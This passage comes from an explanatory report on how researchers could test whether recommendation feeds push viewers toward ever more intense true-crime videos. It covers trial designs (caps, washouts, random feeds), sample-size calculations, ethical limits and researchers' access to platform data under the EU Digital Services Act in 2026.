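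Based on both results, the researchers' model attributes 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. This is more than 22 minutes because giving in to temptation today also raises use tomorrow. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade, and it varies between people, from under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to over 100 for 13%.

Neither result concerns intensity, because Phone Dashboard didn't record what people watched or read inside an app. If the woman in the true-crime example had taken part, the data would have shown steady use of about three hours a week for all five weeks.

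### Changing how strong the videos are

A test of escalation would have to change the intensity of what people watch and then observe what they choose. Kirk and colleagues' trial of AI companions varied intensity, but participants couldn't switch to a warmer version.

A study would need to distinguish the three explanations modeled earlier: taste discovery (a fixed taste for videos at 5), tolerance with recovery, and a lasting set-point shift, in which the viewer's reference point doesn't fall back during a break.

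In one design, a platform rates its videos for intensity and, for ten weeks, caps recommendations at a rating of 2 for a randomly chosen half of its new true-crime viewers. It then lifts the cap. If a murder trial in the news was making everyone want stronger videos, the capped viewers should jump straight to the level of the others. If each viewer's own past viewing drives the rise in intensity, they should resume climbing from near 2.

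But the cap can't separate discovery from tolerance with recovery. A discovering viewer who has seen nothing above 2 doesn't yet know that she likes a 5, so she moves up step by step, just as a viewer developing tolerance would. Researchers could instead show capped viewers one much stronger video and ask them to rate it, since only the discovering viewer should like it.

A washout could work like the bonus, by paying viewers to watch no true crime for five weeks. Afterwards, everyone should choose from the same page, with an equal number of videos at each intensity. Otherwise the recommender may fill the page from the viewer's old profile, and her first choices would partly reflect what she watched before the break.

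In a third design, some new users get a random feed for five weeks, with videos spread evenly across intensities from 1 to 5, whatever they watched before. The discovering viewer comes across a 5 in her first week and learns that she likes it sooner than she otherwise would. For viewers with tolerance, the reference point moves towards the average video, which is a 3. A milder version would be a diversified feed that reserves perhaps a third of its places for other intensities and kinds of crime. It would produce a smaller difference, but fewer people would leave because of videos they couldn't stand.

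Finally, researchers could follow new users from their first day without changing anything. These users would be the comparison group for the other designs, and researchers would not have to guess what people had watched before the study.

The table shows the intensity each model predicts when viewers can choose freely. It uses the same speeds as before and assumes that people with the random feed watch everything it plays.

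| Design | Taste discovery | Tolerance with recovery | Lasting set-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users, ordinary feed, after 5 weeks | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| New users, ordinary feed, after 10 weeks | 4.6 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| Cap at 2 for 10 weeks, then free choice | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 5 weeks of viewing, 5 weeks off, then free choice | 3.7 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Random feed for 5 weeks, then free choice | 5.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

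Only the random feed gives three clearly different results, and that assumes, generously, that one week is enough to discover a taste. The washout gives the sharpest test of tolerance with recovery. Combining the two would be better than either alone. A trial could assign the random feed and the washout independently, as Allcott and colleagues did with the bonus and the limits, so that the same participants serve for both tests.

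The exact numbers depend on invented speeds, so a real trial should test the direction of each predicted difference. For example, discovery predicts that the random feed will lead to stronger choices at five weeks than the ordinary feed, while tolerance with recovery predicts slightly milder ones.

Researchers should register these predictions before they see any results. They would have to specify the intensity scale, how large a rise counts as escalation, and how long the rise must last. Otherwise, they could easily choose a threshold afterwards that gave them the result they expected. Allcott and colleagues submitted their plan on the day they began collecting data on the treatments' effects, and listed five ways they later departed from it. A study of escalation could also register a forecast for each person at week five and check it at week twenty.

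### How many people a trial would need

If escalation is rare, a trial needs a lot of people to detect a change in it. Suppose that 2% of users with the ordinary feed escalate, and that a cap would halve this to 1%. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With 2% and 1%,

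n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

On average, 46 people would escalate in one group and 23 in the other. The number needed changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Share escalating | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2% against 1% | 2,300 |
| A quarter of the escalation that the cap would prevent happens elsewhere | 2% against 1.25% | 4,500 |
| The measure catches 80% of escalating users and wrongly flags 10% of the rest | 2% against 1%, measured as 11.4% against 10.7% | 31,500 |
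| The trial takes only people whose viewing is already getting stronger | 20% against 10% | 200 |

In the third row, false alarms outnumber real cases in both groups and almost hide the difference between them, so money could be better spent on improving the measure than on recruiting more people. A university could afford the trial in the last row, but the 20% is a guess, and such a trial couldn't show how escalation begins or how common it is among users in general.

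The phone experiment had 1,933 people in its final analysis, enough to detect a change in average minutes but not a halving of something that affects one person in fifty. Detecting that halving would take two groups of 2,300. The experiment's adverts reached about 3.3 million people, so at the same rate they would have to reach nearly 8 million to recruit both groups. A platform could find that many participants far more easily, as Facebook did for its test on borderline nudity.

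A trial also has to keep dropout low. Allcott and colleagues lost only 5.6% of participants after telling them which group they were in. They had first asked everyone to complete two surveys, so that unreliable participants would leave early. Just before assigning the treatments, they invited people to drop out or commit to finishing, and they held back most of the payment until the end.

### Enjoyment, regret and limits

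A trial would need to measure enjoyment as well as intensity to show whether anyone was better off with milder videos. Researchers could ask for a rating right after each video in a small random sample, since asking after every video might cause boredom. In the phone experiment, participants answered three text messages a week for nine weeks. Paid participants answer far more reliably than ordinary users of a platform, so their ratings could show whether someone's enjoyment was falling while the intensity of her viewing rose.

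Regret is harder to measure, because people may regret an evening's viewing just after it and think nothing of it a week later. One approach is to ask viewers every Sunday what mix of mild and graphic videos they would like that week, then compare their answers with what they pick. Allcott and colleagues use a similar test to separate addictive features from merely engaging ones, both of which increase the time people spend. A feature is addictive if people use it but would choose in advance not to have it.

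People's forecasts of their own behaviour may also be useful. Participants predicted the lasting effect of the bonus fairly well but hardly acted on that knowledge. Those who knew the bonus was coming cut their use by only about 5 minutes a day in the three weeks before it started. So a viewer might correctly expect that graphic videos will make her want more of them and still watch one tonight.

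Letting people limit their own viewing later could show whether they endorse how it has changed. At the end of the trial, every group should get the same tool for limiting graphic videos, with the same instructions. The instructions matter because Allcott and colleagues, in their phone experiment, walked people through setting limits and suspect that the tool would have had less effect otherwise. Researchers could also ask capped viewers whether they want to keep the cap and what they would pay for it. In the phone experiment, people gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits tool for three more weeks.

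General well-being is probably too insensitive a measure to be the main outcome. The bonus raised a well-being index by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration, with no detectable change in happiness, anxiety or depression. A simple comparison would need about 1,900 people per group to detect a difference that small.

### When people go elsewhere

A cap could appear to work because viewers found graphic videos on another platform. In the phone experiment, people with time limits saved 22 minutes but moved about 12 of them to other apps. They also estimated that they spent about 4 more minutes a day using the restricted services on other devices. The bonus had no detectable effect on the use of other apps, and people who got it reported using the same services about 8 minutes less on other devices.

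Allcott and colleagues leave the explanation of this contrast to future work. A cap seems more like the time limits, since it blocks one source without giving people a reason to want less. A trial would therefore need to record use across apps and devices. Screen-time records would show how many minutes moved elsewhere, but researchers would need viewing histories from the other platforms to learn whether the videos there were stronger.

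Some people will refuse to share those histories, so researchers should at least ask both groups the same questions about their viewing on other sites. If total graphic viewing is the same in both groups, the cap has only changed where people watch.

### Raising exposure on purpose

The most direct test would copy the rat experiments by randomly assigning some people to months of stronger videos. This would be very hard to justify, because if the escalation hypothesis is right, the trial would cause the harm it was meant to study, and if the shift in the set point lasts, the researchers couldn't undo it. A cap tests much the same causal claim by lowering exposure instead.

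The random feed also raises exposure for some people. A newcomer who would have started with videos at 1 gets videos averaging 3, including some crime-scene footage. Researchers could reduce the risk by leaving out the strongest material, admitting only adults and letting people skip anything. Each precaution weakens the test a little. If viewers skip everything above 2, for instance, they are capping their own exposure instead of watching a random mix.

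Informed consent is another difficulty, because people who know that a study is about escalation may watch milder videos to look better. The adverts for the phone experiment didn't mention phone use, and the researchers never told the comparison group about the limits tool, though everyone agreed to have their screen time recorded. In a trial with graphic footage, researchers would at least have to warn people beforehand that they might see it, but could wait until the end to explain the hypothesis.

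Keeping some participants on the ordinary feed may not be safe, since that feed may be driving their escalation. They would see nothing stronger than they would have seen without the study, but the researchers would be watching any escalation happen. Before the trial starts, the researchers should decide what would make them step in, such as a participant asking for help. Each intervention would reduce the difference between the groups, so a trial that steps in early needs more participants.

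Platforms already run many experiments on users, and some of these experiments have presumably raised exposure to strong material. If outside researchers could get the results, they could study the effects without exposing anyone else.

### What data researchers can get in 2026

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is meant to give researchers access to such results. Article 40 covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox joined the list of covered services in August 2026.

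The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), which sets detailed rules for access to non-public data, took effect on 29 October 2025. Researchers may request, for example, individual users' histories of exposure and engagement, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a platform tries different versions of a feature on different users. Exposure histories would show which videos a person could have chosen, which ordinary logs often don't record.

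The research must concern a "systemic risk" in the EU. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list serious harm to mental well-being as one such risk, so a study of escalation could qualify. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can protect the data. A national regulator should normally decide on an application within 80 working days.

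This route has produced very little so far. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had still approved none by mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS that Bruns (2026) describes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search*. Much of the work falls on Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

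Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe in *If at first you don't succeed* how their team applied for TikTok data on political content the day the portal opened and was rejected almost four months later. The application failed on five of seven points, including its security arrangements and its reasons for requesting those data and time periods. The team couldn't prove that its members worked at universities because the documents weren't in an official language of the deciding authority. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and data-protection staff from the start.

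Following people across platforms would be harder still because researchers must apply separately for each one, as Bruns notes. A study of whether capped viewers move from YouTube to TikTok would need two approvals and a lawful way to match people across both sets of records.

Researchers can get public data more easily, but it is of little use for studying escalation because public posts don't show who watched them. Access also depends on the company. On the blog Snurblog, Bruns reports that TikTok approved about three quarters of applications and X rejected about three quarters. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

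Britain has no better solution yet. A taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers to accessing social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Researchers could miss the opportunity to study default time limits for American teenagers, which Meta has agreed to introduce, subject to court approval. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work. If Meta introduced the limits to different groups at different times, outsiders with access to the data could compare teenagers who had them with those who did not yet have them.

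Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers access to data but doesn't let them run trials on a platform. They could run one without the company's help, because the DSA also requires very large platforms to offer a recommender that isn't based on profiling. Researchers could recruit volunteers in Europe and pay a random half to switch to it for five weeks. This feed might rank videos by popularity or date rather than at random, but the viewer's history would no longer determine what she saw.

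The volunteers would probably have to record their own viewing. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025; final version adopted September 2026), a platform should stop collecting and processing personal data to profile users while this feed is on. The recommender might then start from the volunteers' old profiles when they switched back. To see whether their tastes had changed, the researchers would need to have them choose from a standard page before they switched back.
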